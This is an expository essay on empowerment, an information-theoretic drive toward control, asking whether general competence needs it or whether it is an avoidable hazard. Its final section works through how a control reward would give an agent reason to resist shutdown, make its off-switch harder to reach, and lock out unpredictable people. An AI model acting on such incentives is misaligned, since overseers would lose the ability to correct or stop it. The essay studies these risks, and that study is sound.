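# Is a drive toward control necessary for general competence, or a hazard that can be left out?

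## What a drive toward control is, and what it would mean to need one

In artificial intelligence research, a drive toward control is a motive that makes an agent prefer situations where its own actions can bring about many different outcomes. A robot with this drive would leave a cupboard for an open room even if it had no task in either. In 2005, researchers at the University of Hertfordshire defined the idea mathematically and called it *empowerment*. Others have since used it to steer simulated agents through mazes, block worlds and video games.

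Researchers disagree about whether a capable machine needs a drive toward control. Some hold that an agent able to learn anything must value having many options and much influence over its surroundings. Others hold that rewarding an agent for control builds in a motive to seek power, and that engineers can make capable agents without it. How much these positions conflict depends on what "control" and "need" mean.

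### Agents, states and rewards

An *agent* is anything that takes in observations and picks actions, such as an animal, a robot, or a program that plays a game. The *state* is the situation at one moment (in chess, the position of the pieces and whose turn it is), and the agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Most of the debate comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much *reward* as possible. Reward is a number the agent receives after each action.

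An *extrinsic* reward measures success at a task that the designer has chosen, such as winning a game. An *intrinsic* reward comes from the agent's own experience. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, allows an intrinsic reward to depend only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, not on hidden facts about the environment. The term comes from psychology, where intrinsic motivation is the tendency of intelligent creatures to explore, learn and grow without being offered a specific outside reward (Kiefer, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*).

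Control is only one candidate for an intrinsic reward. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, contrast it with the more familiar ones, which reward curiosity, novelty or gains in information. A curious agent that has many options where it is, but has explored very little else, would move on. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's first years, note that an agent with a drive for control would be perfectly satisfied there, and they treat the two drives as complements.

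Here, saying that an agent *values* something means either that it is rewarded for that thing or that its learned policy consistently pursues it, even when that means giving up something else. Neither implies that the agent feels anything.

### Measuring control in bits

An agent's control can be measured by how much its choice of action determines what happens next, and information theory provides a way to calculate this. Counting the actions open to the agent doesn't work. A hundred actions may all lead to the same result, in which case the agent controls nothing, or the same action may lead to different results on different days.

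Start with *entropy*, which measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, eight equally likely outcomes have three, and a certainty has none. *Conditional entropy*, H(S′ | A), is the uncertainty that remains about the next state S′ once the action A is known. The difference between the two is the *mutual information*:

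I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The mutual information between an agent's actions and the next state is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about that state, measured in bits. It depends on the agent's habits as well as on the world. If an agent always presses the same button, the mutual information is zero, however powerful the other buttons are.

*Channel capacity* gets rid of the dependence on habit. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced it for communication lines: it is the largest mutual information that any pattern of sending could achieve over a given line. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treated an agent's actions as the message it sends and its later sensor readings as the message it receives. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel. Written for an agent that observes its state s in full, it is

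E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s) = max over p(a) of ( H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) )

where p(a) is the probability with which the agent picks each action. For a longer horizon, A stands for a sequence of n actions and S′ for the state n steps later.

The first term on the right-hand side measures the variety of outcomes the agent can bring about, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome remains when the action is known. So an agent scores high only if it can reliably reach each of many different outcomes.

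A dial with random effects shows why the second term is needed. Suppose a dial has eight settings and is wired to a lamp with eight colours, and every turn lights a colour at random, whatever the setting. The variety is three bits, but so is the unpredictability, because knowing the setting doesn't help predict the colour. Empowerment is therefore zero. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, compares this kind of world with a static one, in which every action leads to the same outcome. Empowerment is zero there too, but because there is no variety. Even partial noise reduces empowerment by a surprising amount. A perfect two-way switch gives one bit, while by Capdepuy's calculation a switch that does the opposite of what it should one time in four gives about 0.19 bits.

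### A five-by-five grid

If the world has no noise, the second term vanishes, and empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinct states that the agent can reach. That makes small cases easy to do by hand. Klyubin and his co-authors used an endless grid on which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, wherever it starts, so no place is better than another. Walls change that. Take the same five actions on a grid five cells wide and five high, where a step into the wall leaves the agent where it was:

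| Starting cell | Cells within one step | Empowerment | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Middle of an edge | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

In the corner the agent still has five actions, but two of them run into walls and so have the same effect as staying put. If the agent picks among the five with equal probability, it stays where it is three times in five, and the mutual information is only 1.37 bits. The maximum in the formula is 1.58 bits, which the agent reaches by choosing so that it is equally likely to end up in each of the three possible cells.

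An agent whose reward is its own empowerment will walk to the centre of this grid and stay near it, even though no one specified the centre as a goal.

Two of the designer's choices shape that behaviour. One is the horizon. With eight steps, the agent can reach all 25 cells from any starting point, so every cell earns the same reward, 4.64 bits. Salge and his co-authors call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do everything from everywhere gets no guidance from counting its options.

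The other choice is what counts as an outcome. Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on their endless grid and computed empowerment five steps ahead. If the agent's sensor reports only its own position, it scores 5.93 bits everywhere. If the sensor also reports the box's position, the score rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box. The agent's actions have the same physical effects in both cases, but empowerment counts only influence that the agent can perceive. It also ignores whether that influence is useful. In *Empowerment*, their companion paper of the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv observe that an animal in total darkness would gain empowerment from being able to produce a flash that it can see.

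Engineers therefore have to decide what the agent should be driven to control. When Ji and colleagues trained agents in Crafter, a small Minecraft-like game, they computed empowerment over the agent's inventory alone. If they had included health and hunger, they would have rewarded the agent for controlling those numbers precisely, including for skill at lowering its own health.

### Having options and using them

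Empowerment depends on the agent's state and how the world responds to actions, not on what the agent does in that state. An agent at the centre of the grid has 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment even if it stands still.

Capdepuy distinguished potential from actual information flow for this reason, and the current terms are *potential* and *effective* empowerment. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with a hiker in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. A hiker who stays at the peak of a mountain is in control in the sense that many trails lead down and she could go almost anywhere. She exerts control when she sets off down one trail or another. Potential empowerment measures the control available at the peak, while effective empowerment measures the control exerted through a particular set of descents.

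The formal version uses *skills*, which are learned behaviours that the agent can select and carry out. Skills differ in where they lead. Let Z be the label of the skill that the agent selects in state s, and let S₊ be a state that it visits later. The effective empowerment of the agent's repertoire of skills is the mutual information I(Z; S₊ | s), which is high if someone who saw where the agent ended up could work out which skill it had picked. Potential empowerment is the highest value that any repertoire could reach from s. A repertoire the agent has already learned therefore gives a lower bound on the potential empowerment of s, and *Scaling Empowered Agents* uses this bound to estimate potential empowerment in worlds too large for exact calculation.

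The distinction matters for the dispute because the two quantities create different incentives when used as rewards. Many existing skill-learning methods reward something close to effective empowerment. They reward the agent for behaving in distinguishable ways from wherever it starts. Such an agent can learn a large repertoire of skills with no incentive to move toward places where it would have more options. A reward for potential empowerment creates that incentive, because the agent earns it by being where many options are available, whether or not it ever uses them. So evidence that skill learning works is not yet evidence that an agent must value control over its future.

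### Ability, means, end, and power over people

Four things go by the name of control in this literature.

The plainest sense of control is the ability itself. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) remark in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that a car with a full tank has more empowerment than a car with an empty one, since it can realise more outcomes. The car has no drive toward anything. Capdepuy uses the word "prerequisite" about ability in this sense. He argues that a bacterium that lives on sugar must be able to sense sugar and move toward it before it can behave adaptively, and adds in a footnote that even this requirement fails if the sugar is everywhere. This is a persuasive argument for *having* some control, but it doesn't show that the bacterium, or anything else, has to *value* control.

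An agent may also seek control as a means to something else, as when it picks up a key because the parcel is behind a locked door. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the standard account of such instrumental goals. Its thesis of instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, including resources and survival. Or an agent may seek control for its own sake, which philosophers and AI researchers call a *terminal* or final goal.

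Behaviour often doesn't reveal whether a system seeks control as a means or as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) opens with a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream, either because she likes them better or because she wants to be healthy. The paper shows that an AI system that confuses these two kinds of goal can produce very bad outcomes in certain environments. For control, the difference shows when control and the task conflict. Suppose a robot on the five-by-five grid has to deliver a parcel to the corner and then wait there. If it seeks control as a means, it goes to the corner and waits, because low empowerment doesn't reduce its reward, whereas if it seeks control as an end, it loses reward for every step it spends in the corner.

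A control reward makes control an end for the agent, even where the designer wants it only as a means. The Hertfordshire group acknowledged this. They hypothesised that evolution might have given animals a general preference for having options as a proxy for fitness, because death comes too rarely and too late to be a useful learning signal. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) describe the drive as the proximate cause of the behaviour and reproductive success as the ultimate cause, and the drive can persist when it no longer serves fitness. Both sides of the dispute can accept that description, but they disagree about whether a machine needs the proxy.

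Power over people is different from empowerment. The formula for empowerment has no term for other people, and an agent alone on a grid can maximise it without affecting anyone. When agents share an environment, the effect on others depends on that environment. The 2013 survey reports situations in which one agent's empowerment can rise only if another's falls, and others in which all agents have plenty of empowerment even when each selfishly maximises its own.

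Writers on AI risk do not all define "power" the same way. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) uses "power-seeking" to cover efforts to gain and keep influence over the environment, including efforts to keep options open. In that sense, an agent that walks to the middle of an empty grid to keep its options open is already seeking power, and a drive toward control is a hazard by definition. It is more useful to define power-seeking narrowly, as gaining or keeping control *beyond what the task calls for*, including control over people or over one's own shutdown. Whether a control reward leads to power-seeking is then an empirical question about how agents behave.

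Empowerment, measured in bits, is also a poor guide to whether people get what they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, distinguish empowerment from power, the ability to attain one's goals, and show that a person can have a lot of empowerment over things that are irrelevant to their goals. If the "north" and "south" buttons on the grid are swapped, empowerment stays at 2.32 bits, but anyone who hasn't heard about the swap will go south when trying to go north. The paper also separates two worries that are easily confused, that an AI system may amass power and that people may lose theirs.

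### Three claims inside the word "prerequisite"

Ji and colleagues begin *The Geometry of Empowerment* with the sentence "An intelligent agent should be in control of its future." This could mean that control is a sign of intelligence, that it helps intelligence, or that intelligence requires it. General competence is the ability to do well on a wide range of tasks, including ones not known during training. The claim that control is a prerequisite for general competence is similarly ambiguous, with at least three readings.

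The *necessity* claim is that no learner can become generally competent without valuing control. The usual argument is that a learner that cannot foresee its tasks has reason to keep its options open. A single generally competent learner that did not value control would refute the claim. A program trained only on task rewards may learn to collect tools because they help with its tasks, and it then values control as a means. The claim is much stronger, and much more relevant to how engineers should train agents, if it says the learner must value control as an end.

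On the *advantage* reading, learners that value control do better in practice than learners that don't. This can hold in one environment and fail in another. It also depends on which agent they are compared with, since it is easier to outperform an agent with no intrinsic reward than a curious one. In its "AI Empowerment Hypothesis", the survey proposes only that empowerment generates behaviour that is beneficial for a range of goals, so the hypothesis fits this reading. Theorems that link empowerment to later success at tasks support this reading where their assumptions hold.

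*Convergence* is the claim that any competent agent ends up seeking control, whether or not anyone rewards it for doing so. Like necessity, it implies that every competent agent seeks control, but it treats control-seeking as a result of competence rather than a cause. If necessity is true, an engineer who removes the drive loses the competence, whereas under convergence an engineer can leave out the reward for control and still get a competent agent, but that agent will seek control anyway.

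The argument for convergence starts from Bostrom's thesis, but philosophers have recently questioned whether agents would pursue power just because it is useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that power would make many goals easier to achieve from the claim that agents will pursue it. The second claim is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals at once and may not be willing to sacrifice the rest for one of them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but doubts that it predicts much, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

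Someone who thinks a drive toward control is an *avoidable hazard* can accept some of this. They can grant that competent agents value some control as a means. But they must deny the strong form of necessity, because if competence requires control as an end, nobody can leave out the drive and keep the competence. They must also deny convergence, at least on power beyond what the task requires. Their view is compatible with an agent opening a door to get to the next room, but if every competent agent came to resist shutdown, leaving out the control reward would not avoid the hazard.

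The view that a drive toward control can be left out is compatible with the drive being an advantage. A control reward might make agents learn faster and still be a bad idea, in which case leaving it out would mean giving up that faster learning.

Calling the drive a hazard assumes that rewarding control makes power-seeking more likely, a claim that none of the three readings includes. Someone can reject that claim and still agree that the reward is optional. Someone can also hold that the drive is both necessary and dangerous, in which case the remaining choice is how to limit it, or whose control the agent should work to increase.

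## The case that an open-ended learner must value its options

An open-ended learner keeps acquiring new abilities without a fixed list of tasks. Since nobody knows what tasks it will face, nobody can write a reward for preparing for them. Researchers who think such a learner must value control start from this problem. They argue that the learner will do better at its next task, whatever that is, if it can still reach many different outcomes.

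### Waiting where the options are

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, made this argument about animals, suggesting that they might use empowerment as a guide where evolution had not yet supplied a more specific drive. Such a guide must work in any environment and require looking only a short way ahead. They compared empowerment to *mobility* in strategy games such as Othello, where the number of moves available to a player is a good indicator of how well she is doing. On their account, sugar around a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person are all forms of mobility, because each brings more options.

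They tested the idea on a standard problem from control engineering. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and a controller has to keep it from falling by pushing the cart left or right. Designers normally make keeping the pole upright the controller's goal, but Klyubin and his co-authors left that goal out. At each step of the simulation, the controller chose whichever push led to the more empowered state, and this was enough to keep the pole upright.

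They also raised an objection to their own result: someone might want the pole to fall to the right, and a cart that maximises empowerment will never let it. They answer that upright is still the best position in which to wait for a goal, because a controller can easily let an upright pole fall to the right but will struggle to raise a fallen one. So if an agent doesn't know which goal may suddenly emerge, a highly empowered state is a good guess at where to be when one does.

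Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this by judging how prepared they would be, not by imagining their whole lives with and without it. The AI Empowerment Hypothesis applies this idea to machines, proposing that empowerment produces behaviour useful for a range of goals. In support, their survey cites pole balancing and agents that find the centre of a maze, and adds that an agent that avoids losing its options will avoid getting stuck.

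The survey acknowledges that an agent that maximises empowerment won't go to the state someone wants it to reach if that state is not highly empowered. It doesn't present the evidence for the hypothesis as conclusive, and it leaves open when maximising empowerment helps with a task that somebody specifies later. More than a decade afterwards, Ji and colleagues called their theorem, which holds for worlds with a finite set of distinct states, a partial answer.

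An agent that always keeps its options open might never use them. Klyubin and his co-authors reply that this depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Chasing prey uses a predator's time and energy, which reduces its options for the next few minutes, but a meal prolongs its life and so gives it more options later. With a long enough horizon, they argue, maximising empowerment includes pursuing particular targets. This works for food, since an animal that doesn't eat will soon have no options, but not for delivering a parcel to the corner of a room, which leaves the robot with no more options than before. A long horizon can also make every place equally empowered, as it did on the five-by-five grid.

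### What an option is worth

A small calculation shows how much an agent gains from keeping its options open. Suppose an agent has to choose a position now, and will later learn how valuable each outcome is and pick the best one it can still reach. Each outcome's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independent of the others.

An agent that can reach only one outcome gets 0.5 on average. With n outcomes, the chance that all of them are worth less than x is xⁿ, so the average value of the best one is

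∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n / (n + 1)

In a world without noise, an agent that can reach n outcomes has log₂ n bits of empowerment, so the value of its options can be compared with the number of bits. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a world in which most outcomes are worth little and a few are worth a great deal.

| Outcomes within reach | Empowerment | Average value of the best (values from 0 to 1) | Average value of the best (a few very large values) |
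| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.89 | 2.72 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 0.94 | 3.38 |

A robot on the five-by-five grid must wait until it learns what each cell is worth, and then has time for one step. From the centre it can choose among five cells and averages 0.83. From the middle of an edge it averages 0.80, and from a corner 0.75. A robot rewarded only for its task will therefore wait in the centre, just as a robot rewarded for empowerment would. Its uncertainty about the task already makes the centre the better place to wait, so it doesn't need a reward for empowerment.

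Options are worth having when the agent will later learn something it can still act on. Otherwise, the advantage disappears. If the robot knows from the start which cell is best, it should go and wait there, and the neighbouring cells add nothing. If it never learns the values, it has to pick blindly and averages 0.5 wherever it stands. It also averages 0.5 if all the cells always share the same value, because it then has nothing to choose between.

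Extra options also bring diminishing returns. Going from one outcome to two adds 0.17 to the average task value, while going from eight to nine adds only 0.011. If keeping each extra option open subtracts 0.01 from that value, a sensible agent will stop at nine. Empowerment keeps rising for longer, because every doubling of outcomes adds a full bit. Going from eight outcomes to sixteen adds as much empowerment as going from one to two, but it raises the average task value by only 0.05. An agent with a fixed reward per bit would keep collecting options long after they had stopped helping much with its tasks.

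This levelling off depends on the assumption that no outcome can be worth more than 1. In the last column of the table, values have no upper limit. They follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so the best of n outcomes averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Each doubling of the number of options adds between 0.5 and 0.7, however many the agent already has, so the value of options rises almost linearly with the number of bits. A reward for empowerment is a much better stand-in for future success in this kind of world, where more options give an agent a better chance of finding an exceptional outcome.

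An open-ended learner has a further reason to value its options, because it faces a stream of tasks. Suppose it must choose between a room with two possible outcomes and a room with eight, and the door will lock behind it. It then faces ten tasks in turn, each of which gives the outcomes new values. In the smaller room, the learner gets 0.22 less value per task than it would in the larger one, or 2.2 less in total. If the door didn't lock, it could move to the larger room after the first task. The argument is therefore strongest for losses that can't be reversed and for learners with many tasks ahead.

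### From valuing options to rewarding control

The robot on the grid values control only as a means. This justifies a *reward* for control only if we also assume that the learner can't work out what its options are worth and so needs a signal to use in place of that estimate.

Jacob Cannell defends this step in his essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Evolution favours reproduction, but he estimates that human reproduction lies around 10¹¹ neural clock cycles after birth, and a brain that runs on 20 watts can't plan that far ahead. But health, knowledge and influence serve almost any long-term goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence, so evolution could give people a drive toward control without making them plan for reproduction. Cannell expects the same of artificial intelligence. If most goals call for the same intermediate steps, building in an approximation of those steps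 should help.

He goes on to claim that empowerment accounts for most of human motivation. He includes the drives for power, knowledge and social status, and even fun. Status fits because much of what a person can bring about depends on other people. Curiosity fits because a newborn can't yet predict what its own movements will do, so it has to learn about its body and its surroundings before it can steer anything. Cannell allows some exceptions. Creatures driven by empowerment alone would never mate, so sexual attraction must be separate, and so must the empathy and altruism that bind people to their families and allies. (His main proposal, that AI systems should work to empower people, raises different questions.)

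The claim about human motivation is hard to assess because it can mean two things. Evolution may have favoured curiosity and the pursuit of status because they tended to increase people's control. Or people may want control itself, and pursue the rest for its sake. Only the second would make humans an example of a general learner that values control. Klyubin and his co-authors lean toward something like the first. They think it unlikely that biology measures empowerment directly, and suggest that empowerment might guide evolution for a while and then turn into specific drives such as hunger or avoiding pain. An animal that evolved this way would act as if it valued options in the situations its ancestors met, but would have no general drive toward control. If humans are like this, they show that a general learner doesn't need such a drive.

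The argument is also weaker for machines than for animals. An animal that makes a fatal mistake learns nothing from it. A simulated robot can attempt thousands of tasks, and if it does better when it waits in the centre, ordinary reinforcement learning can learn the difference between 0.83 and 0.75 from task rewards alone. The case for a control reward is stronger where such practice is impossible, either because the learner has no tasks yet or because the important losses happen only once. With no tasks, the extrinsic reward is zero everywhere and cannot guide the learner, but its empowerment still varies from place to place.

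Even then, a control reward isn't enough at the start. To calculate its empowerment, an agent has to predict what would happen if it acted differently, which requires a model of the world. Klyubin and his co-authors acknowledge this difficulty. Their method ranks states by importance but doesn't give an agent a way to reach them, and for most of their experiments they needed a model in which they could return the agent to the same situation and try a different action. A beginner has no such model. Cannell answers that curiosity comes first, as a step toward empowerment. But an engineer could just as well reward curiosity directly and see how much control the agent acquires.

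### Learning causes by gaining control

Another argument for the drive is less about future tasks than about how a learner comes to understand the world. In *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* (2024), the psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed that empowerment could connect reinforcement learning with research on how people learn about causes. Yiu, Allen and colleagues, including Gopnik, develop the argument alongside experiments with children in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025).

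The argument starts from the interventionist account of causation, which holds that X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain, so the barometer doesn't cause the storm. The way to discover a cause is therefore to change something and see whether the outcome changes. An agent whose actions carry a lot of information about what happens next has found such causal relations. Yiu and her co-authors conclude that an agent that learns an accurate causal model will necessarily gain empowerment, and that an agent that gains empowerment will arrive at a more accurate model, even if the model is only implicit in what it does.

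Suppose the wiring of a two-way lamp switch reverses at random from day to day, and a small flag beside the switch shows how it is wired that day. An agent that ignores the flag can't predict from the switch's position whether the lamp will be on, so it has zero bits of control. Once it learns what the flag means, it can turn the lamp on or off at will, which gives it one bit of control gained purely by learning a causal fact.

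Klyubin and colleagues had already found an example of the reverse, in which seeking control led to knowledge. They used AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which made tilting movements while an infrared sensor measured a distance two seconds after each one. Sometimes there was a book in front of the robot. The researchers ran an evolutionary search for a one-bit memory that would maximize the robot's empowerment, using only a record of its own actions and sensor readings. In versions of the experiment where the book significantly affected the robot's control, the best memories usually gave it nearly as much empowerment as it would have had if it had been told whether the book was there.

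Gopnik and her co-authors add that an agent can close the gap between its model and the world by changing either one. A scientist revises the model, while an engineer changes the world, for instance by building a car in which pressing a pedal produces motion, a causal relation that didn't exist before. Both kinds of change increase empowerment. Yiu and her co-authors think that building a better causal model is by far the most effective way to gain control, whereas reinforcement learning researchers usually picture an agent that moves to better states.

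They also see a practical advantage over curiosity. An agent rewarded for gaining information can get stuck watching television static, because the static is always new. An agent rewarded for empowerment has no reason to stay, since nothing it does affects the pattern. Looking for what its own actions can change also narrows an agent's search for causes, which would otherwise cover too many possible models to manage. An infant who notices that a moving stick pushes things around can later use one to pull in a toy. Some forms of curiosity avoid the problem with static, however. Salge and colleagues describe an earlier design, artificial curiosity, that steers an agent away from both the fully predictable and the purely random.

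The claim that causal knowledge *necessarily* increases empowerment is too strong. Someone who learns what makes a distant star explode gains no influence over the star. Control can also increase without any learning, as when a robot rolls from the corner of a room to the middle. The basic formula for empowerment is also a problem, because it counts every outcome that some sequence of actions would produce, whether or not the agent could find the sequence. Cannell points out that some fairly short string of characters, typed into the internet today, would give a person control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The formula counts that money as within reach, although nobody could work out what to type. Knowledge is much more closely linked to the control an agent can plan to use, and Cannell argues that a practical measure would have to be limited to that. Yiu and her co-authors recognise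 that the mathematics is incomplete. The standard theory of causal models treats an experimenter's actions as coming from outside the model, while reinforcement learning usually has no formal way of building a causal model out of actions. They say that connecting the two would be very desirable.

Even if learning causes and gaining control are as closely linked as Gopnik believes, a learner doesn't need a reward for control. Any learner that came to understand causes would also gain control, so an engineer could reward either process and get both. For example, a learner rewarded for predicting the effects of its own actions would discover the flag beside the lamp and acquire its one bit of control without ever valuing control. The argument supports only the weaker claim that a control reward is a good way to direct a learner's experiments.

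### Does an ideal learner maximise empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that a learner with no practical limits would end up maximising empowerment just by becoming optimal. They intend this as a warning. If they are right, even an AI scientist whose only goal is to find the truth would come to seek power.

The argument uses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, updates the weight it gives each one as evidence arrives, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. No real computer could run it. A later variant, Self-AIXI, avoids the exhaustive search by predicting its own behaviour. It keeps a weighted mixture of possible policies, written ζ, and improves it with experience. Under suitable assumptions,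 its performance approaches that of the optimal policy, π*.

Hayashi and Takahashi measure how far the mixture still is from the optimal policy by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(π* ‖ ζ) = Σ π*(a) log ( π*(a) / ζ(a) )

The divergence between the two policies is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. If the optimal policy always goes north and the mixture goes north with probability one half, the divergence is one bit.

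They then turn to *variational empowerment*, an estimate of empowerment for worlds where the exact figure is too hard to compute. A model looks at where the agent ended up and guesses which actions it took, and the better the guesses, the higher the estimate. By identifying the model's guesses with ζ and the correct answers with π*, they arrive at an expression with two parts:

variational empowerment = − (sum of D(π* ‖ ζ) over the coming steps) + I(Z; H)

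Here Z is a sequence of actions, H is the history that follows, and I(Z; H) is the mutual information between them. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the divergence falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi treat this as equivalent to maximising variational empowerment, and conclude that AIXI, which Self-AIXI approaches in the limit, maximises empowerment.

The conclusion doesn't follow. When the divergence reaches zero, the part of the expression that measures the policy gap is at its maximum, but the mutual-information part may not be. Hayashi and Takahashi define the mutual-information part as a maximum over all the ways the agent could act, so at any given moment it depends on where the agent is and how the world works. Bringing ζ closer to π* doesn't change it. It only improves the estimate, which starts too low and rises until it matches the true empowerment.

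An optimal agent goes wherever the reward is, even if it could still increase its true empowerment by moving somewhere with more options. Suppose the agent on the five-by-five grid gets one point for every step it spends in a particular corner. The optimal policy is to go to that corner and stay there. Once Self-AIXI has learned this policy, its divergence is zero, as the argument requires, but it has given up control to act optimally, because one-step empowerment is lowest in the corners of the grid.

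The mutual information could also be read as describing what the agent actually does, since the derivation puts the optimal policy into the formula at one point. That reading makes the problem worse, because an agent that always stays in the corner does the same thing every time, so its actions carry no information and the mutual information is zero. Salge and his co-authors warned in their survey that the pattern of actions that defines an agent's empowerment differs from the pattern that an agent driven by empowerment follows.

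The paper's abstract presents the divergence term as an established part of Self-AIXI, but Hayashi and Takahashi explain in an appendix that they added it as a penalty with weight λ. Setting λ to zero restores the original Self-AIXI, and they state that the penalty doesn't change which policy is optimal. The original agent can therefore reach the same ideal performance without the term, so the derivation gives no reason to think that an ideal learner needs a reward for empowerment. The paper contains no experiments that might independently support the conclusion. Its theory assumes unlimited computing power and an agent that assigns the true environment some probability from the start.

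Hayashi and Takahashi also offer a more intuitive argument. Suppose an agent can enter a region with many possible actions or one with few, and both yield the same short-term reward. They suggest that an agent interested only in extrinsic reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment will prefer the larger region. This is true of a short-sighted agent, but AIXI takes all later rewards into account. If the larger region holds eight outcomes of uncertain value and the smaller one holds two, AIXI expects 0.89 from the larger region and 0.67 from the smaller, so it chooses the larger without any reward for control. If nothing it cares about depends on the choice, it is indifferent and loses nothing by choosing the smaller region. Theorems about optimal policies address how often optimal agents prefer states with more options. An agent that could plan like AIXI would have no use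 for a separate control reward, so the case for one has to rest on the limits of real learners.

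## The case for leaving control rewards out of capable agents

Even if a control reward helps a limited learner prepare for tasks it can't foresee, some researchers would leave it out because of what else it encourages. Their argument follows from the definition of empowerment, provided the agent becomes good at collecting the reward. It doesn't require a malicious machine or a bug in the code.

### What a control reward pays for

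Take an agent that receives, at every step, a reward for its task plus a bonus for its empowerment:

r = r_task + β · E(s)

The weight β sets how many points one bit of control is worth.

This agent has no natural point at which to stop seeking control, since every doubling of its options earns the same bonus. Its empowerment over n steps does have a ceiling of n · log₂ k bits, because an agent with k actions can produce at most kⁿ different sequences. On the five-by-five grid, the agent in the centre has already reached its one-step ceiling of 2.32 bits. But a software agent that chooses among 50 commands and looks 1,000 steps ahead has a ceiling of about 5,600 bits, and every new tool it installs raises that ceiling.

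The robot also keeps receiving the bonus after the task is done, because E(s) doesn't depend on the task. Suppose the robot on the grid gets 10 points for taking a parcel to the corner and waiting there for 100 steps, and β is 0.2. E(s) is 0.74 bits lower in the corner than at the centre, so the robot loses about 15 points of bonus by waiting there and scores higher if it stays at the centre with the parcel. Cutting β to 0.02 fixes this case, but the problem returns if the wait is longer than about 680 steps.

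Shutdown is the worst thing that can happen to such an agent. Once it is off, only one future remains, and log₂ 1 is zero. Mutual information can't be negative, so no state scores lower. An agent that earns 2.32 bits a step and discounts each further step by one per cent stands to lose about 232 bits. An agent with only a task reward loses nothing if someone switches it off after it has finished. (Before then it may have an instrumental reason to stay on.)

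Even the possibility of shutdown lowers an agent's empowerment, from log₂ n to (1 − q) · log₂ n, where q is the probability that someone will switch the agent off before its next action takes effect. For the agent in the centre of the grid, a ten per cent risk lowers empowerment from 2.32 bits to 2.09, and the agent can raise it by making its off-switch harder to reach.

Other people affect the formula's result through H(S′ | A, s), the uncertainty that remains once the agent's action is known. For example, suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end, and flipping either one changes the lamp. An agent at the bottom has one bit of control if nobody else is there. If a person at the top flips her switch half the time, unpredictably, the agent's control drops to zero. The agent can recover the bit by learning to predict her or by locking her out of the stairwell, and the formula scores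 both the same. If she does whatever the agent asks, she may even add to its empowerment, because it can then act through her. An agent rewarded for a task has reason to object to her only when she interferes with the task, whereas a control reward penalizes her unpredictability wherever it affects something the agent can sense.

An agent may not act on these incentives, either because it is too weak to find the strategies or because the task is worth more than the control. The incentives are also weaker if the reward is for effective rather than potential empowerment. Still, adding the bonus gives the agent a motive to seek power that the task didn't require. Hayashi and Takahashi make this point when they argue that power-seeking can come directly from maximising empowerment, not only from pursuing some other reward. This observation doesn't depend on their derivation about ideal learners,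 which fails.

### Penalising influence

If rewarding empowerment encourages agents to gain influence, penalising it might encourage them to avoid influence. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) raised this possibility in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while looking for ways to stop agents from doing incidental damage. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its path. Designers can penalise breaking the vase, but they can't list everything else the robot might break. The paper suggests also keeping agents out of positions where they could easily do damage. For example, a cleaning robot shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there.

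Empowerment looks like a natural measure of that kind of potential influence. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, but it has more if it holds the key. The proposal was to reverse the usual sign of β, making it negative.

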